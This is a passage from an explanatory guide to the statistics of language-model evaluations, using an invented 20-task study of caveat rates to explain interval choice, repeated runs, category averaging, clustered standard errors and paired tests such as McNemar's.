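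At 100 tasks, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same design gives coverage of about 87% at 30 tasks, 77% at 10 and 50% at 3. With three tasks and true rates spread evenly, counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. The interval has no width when the count is 0 or 3, so half of the intervals miss the true rate.

The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their intended coverage at all four sizes. The Beta interval did so partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution used to construct the interval. When they tested other distributions and several fixed rates, the Beta interval still generally did at least as well as the textbook one.

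The bootstrap performed about as badly as the textbook interval. It draws thousands of new sets at random from the observed answers, allowing repeats, and uses the spread of their rates as the interval. If none of the observed answers contains a caveat, no redrawn set can contain one, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

Arawjo ran similar simulations with 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, and also drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals:

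| Tasks | Textbook, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Textbook, benchmark samples | Wilson, benchmark samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 80 | 90% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The textbook interval did worse on the simulated data partly because seven of the 12 true rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. It is thus least reliable for properties that are rare or nearly universal, but it isn't fully reliable for rates near the middle either. In Anglin's simulations, its coverage was often around 92.5% for true rates of 50% to 70% with fewer than 50 observations.

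Bowyer and colleagues advise evaluators to use the Wilson or Beta interval for a single rate. They don't set a number of tasks above which the textbook interval is safe, because the threshold depends on the case and the alternatives are no worse on large sets. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results and strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 tasks.

Miller recommends the textbook formula for evaluations with many questions, and the smallest benchmark in Miller's examples has 164. At that size, an observed rate of 25% gives a textbook interval of 18.4% to 31.6% and a Wilson interval of 19.0% to 32.1%, so Miller's advice and the newer advice give nearly the same result. With 20 tasks and the same observed rate, the lower ends of the two intervals differ by 5 points.

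None of the three sources recommends the bootstrap for a simple percentage. Miller considers it unnecessary on large sets, and the other two found its intervals too narrow on small ones. All three start by assuming that tasks are drawn independently, so related tasks need a further correction.

Sources differ on how small a set can be. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 tasks, a cutoff that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. The Wilson interval still has roughly the right coverage below that size, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for the success rates of AI agents with as few as three runs. But for one success in three runs, the interval goes from 6% to 79%, which is too wide to support most decisions.

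### What repeated answers can add

It is usually easier to ask a model the same question again than to write a new task. Repeated answers reduce one part of the uncertainty and leave the other part unchanged. Miller separates the two with this formula for the variance of an observed rate, where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of answers to each:

variance = ( B + W/K ) / n

B is the variance between tasks, because a model is more likely to add a caveat on some tasks than on others. W is the average variance within a task, because the model can answer the same task differently each time. Running each task K times divides the contribution of W by K, but only adding more tasks reduces the contribution of B.

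In Miller's example, the chance that an answer has the property varies evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two answers per task reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by a half and six by five ninths. Even unlimited repeats could not reduce it by more than two thirds. For 20 tasks, Miller's example gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Answers per task | Rate in the wider population | Rate on these 20 tasks only | Wider population, if every answer came from a new task |
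|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

Eighty answers to 20 tasks are therefore only as precise as 40 answers to 40 different tasks.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit on real results. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, and submitted the programs to the site's automatic judge. From B and W they calculated the largest factor by which repeats could reduce the variance:

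ceiling = 1 + W/B

In Miller's example the ceiling is 3, so unlimited repeats would make an interval 42% narrower. The measured ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34 across the 14 models that had comparable settings. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that benefits most. The gain is small because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

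These figures may not apply to measurements of how often a model adds caveats, because Zhou and colleagues measured correctness on one kind of task, at a temperature of 0.3. If a model adds a caveat to about half of its answers to the same request, W would be larger and repeats would help more. An evaluator can check this with a pilot study in which the model answers each task two or three times, since W and B can't be separated with only one answer per task.

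Repeats are most valuable when the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the set. B then disappears from the formula, because the choice of tasks no longer matters, and enough repeats can make the rate as precise as necessary, though this can take many runs. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, ran 11 models 80 times on each of four mathematics contests. On two of the contests, the ranking of the models took an average of 27 and 44 runs to settle into its final order. Another contest could produce a different order.

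Repeating each task can also help more when comparing two models or setups than when estimating a single rate. If both answer the same tasks, some of the variation between tasks cancels out, so a larger share of what remains is variation within tasks, which repeats reduce. In a task-by-task comparison of two typical models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeats lowers the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4 (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

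Finally, repeating a task can show whether a surprising answer was typical. In the invented study, one summary written under the cautious prompt was missing its caveat. If the evaluator ran that task ten times under each setup, they could see whether the caveat is usually missing or was missing only once.

### Why repeats are not new tasks

Suppose the evaluator runs the plain setup five times and the model gives the same answers each time, for a total of 25 caveats in 100 answers. With these numbers, the Wilson interval shrinks from 11%–47% to 18%–34%. But the four extra runs provide no information about other tasks, so the interval for the wider population of tasks should not change.

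Real models vary somewhat between runs, so the error is usually less extreme. Zhou and colleagues had 495 runs of each model on 99 problems under one prompt. When they treated every run as a separate problem, the interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation treated lasting differences between problems as chance. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

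The evaluator should first average the answers to each task, which gives 20 scores in the invented study, one for each task. The variance of these 20 scores, divided by 20, is the variance of the overall rate. To get a Wilson interval from it, the evaluator can use a method that Anglin tested on groups of texts by the same author. The method replaces n in the Wilson formula with an effective number of tasks:

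effective n = p(1 − p) / variance of the overall rate

With the median ceiling from Zhou and colleagues, five answers to each of 20 tasks have an effective n of about 25. At a rate of 25%, the interval runs from 12% to 44%, compared with 11% to 47% for a single run of the 20 tasks. Anglin also recommends reducing the effective n further when there are few groups, because the variance estimate is itself uncertain. This lowers the effective n to about 22, so the 80 extra answers would barely narrow the interval.

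A related mistake is to run the whole evaluation several times and report the spread of the results as the error bar. Wang points out that this spread measures only the variation within tasks. If the model gave identical answers in every run, the error bar would be zero, even though 20 other tasks could produce a very different rate.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

Setting the temperature to zero can change the rate being measured. It can also turn variation within tasks into variation between tasks, which running the same tasks again cannot reduce.

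If the answers in Miller's example are single tokens, then at a temperature of zero each task gets the same answer every time, either yes or no. W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both cases, so with one answer to each of 20 tasks, the standard error is 11.2 points at either temperature. Collecting more answers to the same tasks could reduce it to as little as 6.5 points at a temperature of 1, but would not reduce it at zero.

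Wang found a similar shift in real results on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand short programs. When models were compared, most of the variation came from within tasks at a temperature of 0.8 and from between tasks at 0.2. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

When the answer is a single token, a better way to remove the variation within tasks is to keep the temperature unchanged and record the probability that the model gives to "yes" on each task, instead of sampling an answer. This is as precise as unlimited repeats. It does not work for a caveat in a long answer, because the model could express the caveat in many ways and at many points.

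## What does an average over a few task categories hide?

Under the plain setup in the invented study, 25% of the answers contain a caveat. The rate is 75% for advice, 25% for factual questions and for summaries, and 0% for code and fiction. The overall figure would mislead someone who mostly asks for advice or mostly asks for code. A study with five different categories might also have produced a very different overall figure.

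### Pooled rates and category averages

An evaluator can combine categories in two ways. The pooled rate is the share of all answers that have the property. The category average is the mean of the category percentages, so each category counts equally regardless of size. In the invented study both are 25%, because every category has four tasks. The two can differ when categories differ in size. If 24 of 40 advice answers and 1 of 10 code answers contain a caveat, the pooled rate is 25 of 50, or 50%, while the category average is the mean of 60% and 10%, or 35%.

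The pooled rate estimates how often the property appears in requests with the same mix as the test set, while the category average estimates how often it would appear if every category were equally common. A user's requests may match neither mix. If 80% of a company's requests were for code and 20% for advice, the plain rates in the invented study would predict caveats in 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 75% = 15% of its answers. For a service with 80% advice and 20% factual questions, the prediction would be 65%. Both predictions are very rough because each category has only four tasks.

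The category average also gives small categories a lot of influence. In the example with 50 answers, changing one code answer moves the pooled rate by 2 points and the category average by 5.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, show how much the choice of averaging method can matter. They asked 29 models whether conclusions follow from sentences with words such as "probably" and "must", then calculated each model's accuracy in five ways from the same responses. One method pooled all the responses, and another averaged the accuracies for four categories, which separated valid from invalid conclusions and plain from negated questions. Across the models, the category average was a mean of 3.2 points lower than the pooled accuracy, mainly because the set contains many easy questions with valid conclusions and few negated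 ones with invalid conclusions. Gemma 4 12B had a pooled accuracy of 76.4% but a category average of 67.9%, which moved it from second place to seventh.

A category average also depends on how the tasks are grouped. When Hasan and colleagues gave equal weight to the four categories, average accuracy across the models was 56.5%. When they instead gave equal weight to 13 patterns of inference, it was 60.3%, close to the pooled 59.7%. An evaluator who reports a category average therefore needs to say which categories it includes, and preferably choose them before seeing the results.

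### When the overall rate reverses a comparison

A difference in the mix of tasks can make one setup look better overall when it is worse in every category. In this invented example, setup A is the one with 50 answers from above:

| Setup | Advice | Code | Pooled | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 40 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35% |
| B | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45% |

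Setup B's caveat rate is 10 points higher than A's in both categories, but its pooled rate is 20 points lower. This happens because most of A's answers are advice, where caveats are common under both setups, and most of B's are code, where they are rare. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 article by Edward Simpson. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that the paradox involves no contradiction, since an overall ratio is not the simple average of the ratios in groups of different sizes.

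The reversal disappears if both setups have the same mix of tasks. With half advice and half code, the rates are 35% for A and 45% for B. With 80% advice, they are 50% and 60%. B is also 10 points ahead with any other mix, as long as both setups share it.

This reversal cannot happen when a study gives both setups the same tasks and counts every answer, because the pooled difference is then a weighted average of the category differences. But the mix can still change if some answers are excluded. Suppose both setups start with 40 advice tasks and 40 code tasks, and the evaluator excludes refusals. If the model refuses 30 code tasks under A and 30 advice tasks under B, the remaining answers have the same mix as in the table. To avoid this, the evaluator can count refusals as answers without the property, or compare only the tasks that the model answered under both setups.

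Even with an identical mix, an average can hide a decline in one category, as it did for the models that Thede and colleagues trained further. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three older open models to avoid gender bias and tested them before and after on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" or similar. In all three models, overall accuracy rose for every personal attribute, but accuracy fell significantly on the physical-appearance questions that gave too little information.

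The models improved on the questions that had enough information, and this outweighed their decline on the others. Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, but a true reversal was impossible because the mix of questions was the same before and after.

Rankings of models can also depend on the category. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of pairs of models swapped order between science questions and questions on art and sports. About half of the pairs would swap if the two rankings were unrelated, so the ranking in one category predicts the ranking in the other, but only moderately. Some of the swaps may be due to chance, because models with nearly equal scores change places easily. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a larger shift in a leaderboard that ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. None of the leaderboard's eight Claude models was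 in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

### These five categories, or kinds of task in general

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and the distinction applies to categories as well as tasks. The five categories are a fixed list if a claim is only about them, but a small sample if it is about kinds of task in general. In the second case, the uncertainty has to include the chance that five other categories would have given a different average.

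To calculate that uncertainty, the evaluator can treat the five category rates as five observations:

1. The rates are 75%, 25%, 25%, 0% and 0%, with a mean of 25%.
2. Their distances from the mean are 50, 0, 0, −25 and −25 points. The squares add up to 3,750.
3. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of categories, gives a variance of 937.5 and a standard deviation of 30.6 points.
4. The standard error of the mean is 30.6 / √5 = 13.7 points.
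5. Five observations also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from Student's t distribution, instead of 1.96. The interval is 25% ± 38 points.

The interval around the 25% rate runs from −13% to 63%. Like the textbook interval for small counts, it includes impossible values, in this case negative rates. It extends 38 points in each direction, although the rate can fall by at most 25 points and rise by up to 75.

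Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian method that avoids impossible values. It assumes that each category has its own rate, that these rates vary around an overall rate, and that both the overall rate and the amount of variation are unknown. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. With their starting assumptions, the invented study gives an interval of roughly 10% to 60%. With only five categories, other starting assumptions could move these limits noticeably.

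| Claim about the plain setup | What could have turned out differently | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 20 tasks | The model's answers | Unknown with one answer per task |
| New tasks from the same five categories | The answers and the tasks | About 11% to 47% |
| Kinds of task in general | The answers, the tasks and the categories | Roughly 10% to 60% |

The interval in the middle row is the Wilson interval for 5 of 20. It is probably slightly too wide for that claim, because the evaluator always takes four tasks from each category, which removes some of the variation the formula allows for.

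Even the widest interval understates the uncertainty, because evaluators rarely pick categories or tasks at random. With so few categories, a claim about the fixed list is much easier to defend than a claim about task categories in general.

### How related tasks reduce the information in a study

Categories are only one kind of group. Tasks may also be several questions about one text or several versions of one request. A model that adds a caveat when answering one question about a medicine will probably add one when answering the next, so the second answer provides less new information than an answer to an unrelated question.

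The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. It is 0 if tasks in the same group are no more alike than other tasks, and 1 if all tasks in a group have the same result. Its effect on an average follows from a short calculation. Take m results from one group, each with variance σ², where any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

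( mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² ) / m² = (σ² / m) × ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

For unrelated results it would be σ²/m. The additional factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of tasks is the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative. It equals the actual number of tasks divided by the design effect. The standard error corrected for grouping is the usual standard error multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

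| Tasks per group (m) | Intraclass correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the values in the top two rows to warn about safety tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template, even a correlation of 0.1 means the test provides about 70% less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

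Repeated answers to the same task are the extreme case. In *GYROval* (2026), 30 runs of each scenario at temperature zero hardly differed, so ρ was close to 1 and the design effect was close to 30. Treating each run as a separate task would have made the standard errors about √30, or 5.5, times too small.

In the invented study, the variance of the five category rates, written as fractions, is 0.094. The average variance within a category is 0.150, so with four tasks per category, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.150 / 4 = 0.038 between the rates. That leaves 0.056 for real differences between categories, and ρ is 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.150) = 0.27. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.27 = 1.8. For a claim about kinds of task in general, the 20 tasks therefore give about as much information as 11 unrelated ones, although an estimate of ρ from five categories is very uncertain.

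### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators can also correct for grouping without calculating ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same group. If two tasks in a group both score above the average or both score below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If tasks in a group are unrelated, these products tend to cancel and the usual standard error remains.

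Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and RACE-H has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

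A ratio of 3.05 means a design effect of about 9, so DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. The effect was much smaller for RACE-H, so the size of the correction is hard to guess. It depends on how many questions each passage has and how much the passages differ in difficulty for the model.

The formula is reliable only with many groups. In the invented study, it gives a standard error of 12.2 points, compared with 13.7 from the five category rates. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval is ±24 points instead of ±38. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely when there were few groups. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether models share human illusions about time, used 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates. The researchers clustered the standard errors by template and, as a partial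 remedy, used the t distribution for illusions with few templates.

Grouping does not always matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how rewording affects judges. When they recalculated their intervals after grouping items from the same document or topic, none of their conclusions changed. Their groups were small, averaging two to five items. They also compared two instructions on the same items, so differences in difficulty between topics would largely have cancelled out.

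### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the design effect, a textbook formula from survey research, works on real model evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems built from templates. Each template keeps the structure of a problem and changes details such as the numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempt 20 versions of each of 250 templates, with 64 attempts per version.

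Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems, with 16 of the model's attempts at each. The number of problems and the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same, and only the number of templates changed. Each design was repeated 1,000 times, which shows how far the score moves from one evaluation to the next:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
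|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The score varied 3.5 times as much with ten templates as with 100, but the usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so it missed the model's true score in about half of the evaluations. Two evaluations of the same model could easily differ by 10 points just because they used different templates.

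The templates had so much influence because the correlation (ρ) between results on problems from the same template was about 0.74. If the model could solve one version of a problem, it could usually solve the others. Going from five problems per template to ten therefore lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, while adding templates would lower it much more.

Bootstrapping by resampling whole templates helped, but with ten templates it still gave intervals that were too narrow. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ in advance from a pilot on 15 other source questions. For ten problems per template, the correction factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8. With ten templates, intervals widened by this factor contained the true score about 93% of the time. Coverage was only 76% for a different measure, whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. An evaluator who asks whether a model ever shows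 a property in many attempts should not rely on this correction.

The formula predicted the increase in the standard deviation less accurately, at 2.8 times instead of the 3.5 that Qiu measured, because the evaluations with 100 templates used a large part of the limited supply. These evaluations overlapped heavily, so their scores varied less than the formula predicts. This is also why the usual interval had 99% coverage there instead of 95%. After Qiu included the size of the supply in the calculation, the prediction was almost exact.

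Grouping matters much less when the tasks in a group have less in common. Qiu repeated the analysis with 129 AI systems' public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The median ρ was 0.034. With 40 tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two projects, so the 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. When all 40 came from one project, resampling projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. A correction based on ten other systems' results raised coverage to about 94%.

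These results concern correct answers, so the values of ρ may not apply to caveats or refusals, and the mathematics test used only one small model. But ten versions of the same medical question probably resemble ten versions of a mathematics problem more than they resemble ten tasks from one software project. An evaluator with time for 100 tasks would usually learn more from 100 different requests than from ten versions each of ten requests.

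### When a changing mix looks like clustering

A large ρ does not prove that tasks share a source. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without templates. Qiu divided it into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, then simulated evaluations that each used all the problems from 12 of the groups. The design effect predicted a standard deviation 3.1 times as large as with a fixed mix, close to the measured 2.9. The correction also raised coverage from 58% to 95%.

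The scores varied because some evaluations happened to include more of the hard groups. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels the same in every evaluation, the usual interval had 99% coverage without any correction. The design effect formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variation, whatever the reason, so its fit doesn't show that problems in the same group are dependent in the way that versions of a template are.

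The same applies to the ρ of 0.27 in the invented study. If every repetition of the study would use four tasks from each of the same five categories, differences between categories can't make the overall rate vary, and the standard error is √(0.150 / 20) = 8.7 points. If a repetition could use five other categories, the standard error is 13.7 points. Which one is right depends on whether the evaluator wants to make a claim about these five categories or about a wider set they were drawn from.

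This choice can change conclusions even on large benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For four pairs, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. When Kotawala treated the subjects as groups, the number rose to six, because with about 860 questions per subject, even a ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.9. Treating subjects as groups is relevant to claims about which model is better across academic subjects in general, but unnecessary for claims about these 14 subjects.

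Qiu recommends first fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, then calculating ρ for whatever still varies, such as templates, passages or software projects. This requires a record of where each task came from, which many benchmarks lack. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes grouping prompts by similarity of meaning instead, and finds that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent prompts than their size suggests. The method assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a group, but two similar questions can differ greatly in difficulty, so a record of the sources is more reliable. For a set as small as the invented study's, the evaluator can note which tasks are versions of one another while writing them.

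## How can a real effect of the setup be told from chance?

In the invented study, eight of 20 answers contained a caveat under the cautious system prompt, compared with five of 20 under the plain one. The cautious prompt may have caused this rise of 15 percentage points, but another run of the plain setup might also have produced eight answers with a caveat.

To tell a real effect of the setup from chance, the evaluator gives both setups the same tasks and runs one setup twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed. The evaluator then compares the two setups task by task.

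### Running one setup twice

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressed versions of a model were less accurate than the original. As a control, they ran the unchanged Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command on 25,282 benchmark questions. Between the two runs, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. These 331 changes (1.3% of questions) nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Almost all of the changes were on MATH, where 6.6% of results changed, and four of the six benchmarks had none. A control run on one of those four would have suggested that the model never varies, so the control should use the same tasks as the comparison.

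Repeating identical runs also helps to interpret the effect of rewording. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each at temperature zero on 150 tasks that require a call to a software tool. Only one, three or four of the tasks changed result between runs, depending on the model. When the researchers tried four wordings with the same meaning, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 80% to 82% of the tasks under each. But the spreads they report imply that two wordings gave different results on roughly 3% to 4% of tasks, compared with about 1% for two identical runs. Rewording therefore changed the results of some tasks, although the average hardly changed.

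Scores on small test sets can be much noisier. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that two identical runs over 20 cases scored 5.6 points apart, and that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. In another benchmark from the same group, when researchers repeated whole comparisons without changing anything, the measured differences between conditions varied by a median of 14.4 points and by as much as 32.7, so a 15-point rise there would not be unusual even without a real effect.

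Evaluators should plan the control runs in advance. *SPRING-5* (2026), a benchmark for methods that repair tool documentation for AI agents, first estimated chance variation from cases where a method happened to leave the documentation unchanged. This required no extra runs, but it covered only the groups of tasks whose documentation no method had edited, and it wrongly suggested that the amount of noise depended strongly on the model. The paper now recommends repeated runs on identical documentation.

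If the model in the invented study adds a caveat to a given task with probability x, two runs of the same setup differ on that task with probability 2x(1 − x). When x is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as in Miller's earlier example, this probability averages one third, so about seven of the 20 tasks would differ by chance. Five tasks changed between the plain and cautious setups, so all five changes could be chance. Only a second run of the plain setup would show whether this model varies that much.

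### Why pairing helps

Models tend to add a caveat on some tasks whatever the setup, and on other tasks they don't add one under any setup. If each setup were tested on different tasks, one might happen to get more of the tasks that lead to caveats. Using the same tasks for both setups largely cancels out these differences.

Miller gives the standard error of a difference for both designs. For separate sets of tasks it is

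SE(unpaired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

and for the same tasks it is

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two setups' results across tasks. In the invented study the standard errors are 9.7 points for the plain setup and 11.0 for the cautious one, and r is 0.47. The unpaired standard error is 14.6 points and the paired one 10.7.

The changes alone also give the paired standard error. Each task gets a difference d, which is +1 if it gained a caveat, −1 if it lost one and 0 if it stayed the same. The standard error of the average difference is √(Var(d) / n). The variance is the share of tasks that changed minus the square of the average difference. This gives √((0.25 − 0.15²) / 20) = 0.107, the same 10.7 points.

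Pairing helps more when fewer tasks have different results under the two setups. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for two models with about 50% accuracy whose results differ on 10% of questions, the unpaired formula overstates the standard error 2.2 times. In one of their tests, they stored part of the model's working memory at lower precision, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the fall was more than four standard errors. With the unpaired formula, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points, and the same fall would have been less than two standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing can increase the standard error if a model tends to do badly under one setup on the tasks it does well on under the other, but they expect scores to be positively correlated in language model evaluations.

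The usual 95% interval for the invented study's difference is 15 ± 1.96 × 10.7, or −6 to 36 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow on small sets, as they are for single rates. They suggest a Bayesian alternative, but in Arawjo's simulations a simpler method, the Bonett-Price interval, had better coverage in the worst cases. This method adds two imaginary tasks, one that gained the property and one that lost it, then applies the paired formula. For the invented study, it gives an interval of −9 to 37 points.

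### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Arawjo warns that checking whether two rates' separate intervals overlap, as people often do, doesn't establish whether the difference between them is real. If two rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the rates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But a difference between unpaired rates is already significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors, and a paired difference is usually significant at even less.

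For example, suppose the invented study had 100 tasks with the same percentages, so that 20 tasks gained a caveat and five lost one. The Wilson intervals would be 18% to 34% for the plain setup and 31% to 50% for the cautious one. These intervals overlap, but a paired test gives p = 0.004, so a reader who relied on the overlap would dismiss strong evidence that the prompt has an effect.

### The exact McNemar test

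The paired test in that example is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the tasks that changed. Five of the 20 tasks in the invented study changed. If the cautious prompt had no effect, each change was like a coin flip, as likely to add a caveat as to remove one.

Five coins can land in 32 ways. One of these gives five gains and five give exactly four, which makes six ways to get at least four gains. Another six give at least four losses. The p-value is

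p = (6 + 6) / 32 = 0.375

If the prompt had no effect, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time, so the 15-point rise isn't distinguishable from chance.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test because they only want to detect losses of accuracy. Testing only for gains would halve the p-value here to 0.19. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the evaluator decided before seeing the results that a change in the other direction would not matter.

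With five changed tasks, the two-sided test can't reach the usual 5% threshold, because even five gains and no losses would give p = 2/32 = 0.0625. Getting below 5% takes at least six changes, all in the same direction (2/64 = 0.031). Because the exact test is strict with few changes, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p for sets of 15 to 100 tasks. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the invented study's p-value to 0.22.

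The 15 unchanged tasks affect the size of the difference but not the p-value. Four gains and one loss among 2,000 tasks would also give p = 0.375, but the difference would be 0.15 percentage points instead of 15. The evaluator should therefore report the difference and its interval along with the p-value.

### Repeated answers and graded scores

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per task and setup. The evaluator can use a permutation test if the model answers each task several times or a judge gives scores from 1 to 5. If the setup has no effect, the labels "plain" and "cautious" are interchangeable on every task, and swapping them only reverses the sign of the difference in that task's scores. The test reverses signs in many combinations and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. Chandrahas's software tries every combination for up to 12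 tasks and a random selection for larger sets.

For example, a model answers six tasks ten times under each setup, and the caveat rates change by +40, +30, +20, +20, +10 and −10 points, a total of 110. Six of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs give a total of at least 110 points in either direction, so p = 6/64 = 0.094. For the single answers in the invented study, the permutation test gives p = 12/32 = 0.375, the same p-value as McNemar's test.

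The evaluator has to average the answers to each task first, as for a single rate, and then reverse the sign of each task's difference as a whole. If several tasks are versions of one another, the evaluator should reverse their signs together. Miller also gives a paired standard error for related tasks, which applies the clustered formula to the differences.

Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded scores on small sets. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases, so one extreme score has less influence. Researchers can also turn graded scores into yes-or-no results, for example by counting every score of 4 or 5 as a yes. But this discards information, and Kübler and colleagues found their permutation test more effective.

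### Comparing the five categories

The tests so far treat the tasks as the sample. If the evaluator wants to make a claim about kinds of task in general, the categories are the sample, and there are only five of them. The changes in their caveat rates are:

| Category | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Advice | +25 |
| Factual questions | +25 |
| Summaries | 0 |
| Code | +25 |
| Fiction | 0 |

The mean is 15 points and the standard deviation is 13.7, so the standard error is 13.7 / √5 = 6.1 points. With the multiplier of 2.78 for five observations, the 95% interval is 15 ± 17, or −2 to 32 points.

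If the five categories resemble a random sample of kinds of task, then by this analysis the prompt's average effect across kinds of task is probably between almost nothing and about 32 points, which doesn't establish that the prompt works.

The interval is narrower than the one from the 20 tasks (−9 to 37 points), although the claim is broader. The narrowness is probably luck, because with four tasks per category, variation between tasks alone would give the category changes a standard deviation of about 27 points, twice the observed 13.7. The calculation also assumes that the changes roughly follow a bell curve, and five values that are all multiples of 25 points can't confirm that. A permutation test on the five changes doesn't need this assumption. Only three of the changes are nonzero, so there are eight combinations of signs, and p = 2/8 = 0.25.

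### Does the effect differ between categories?

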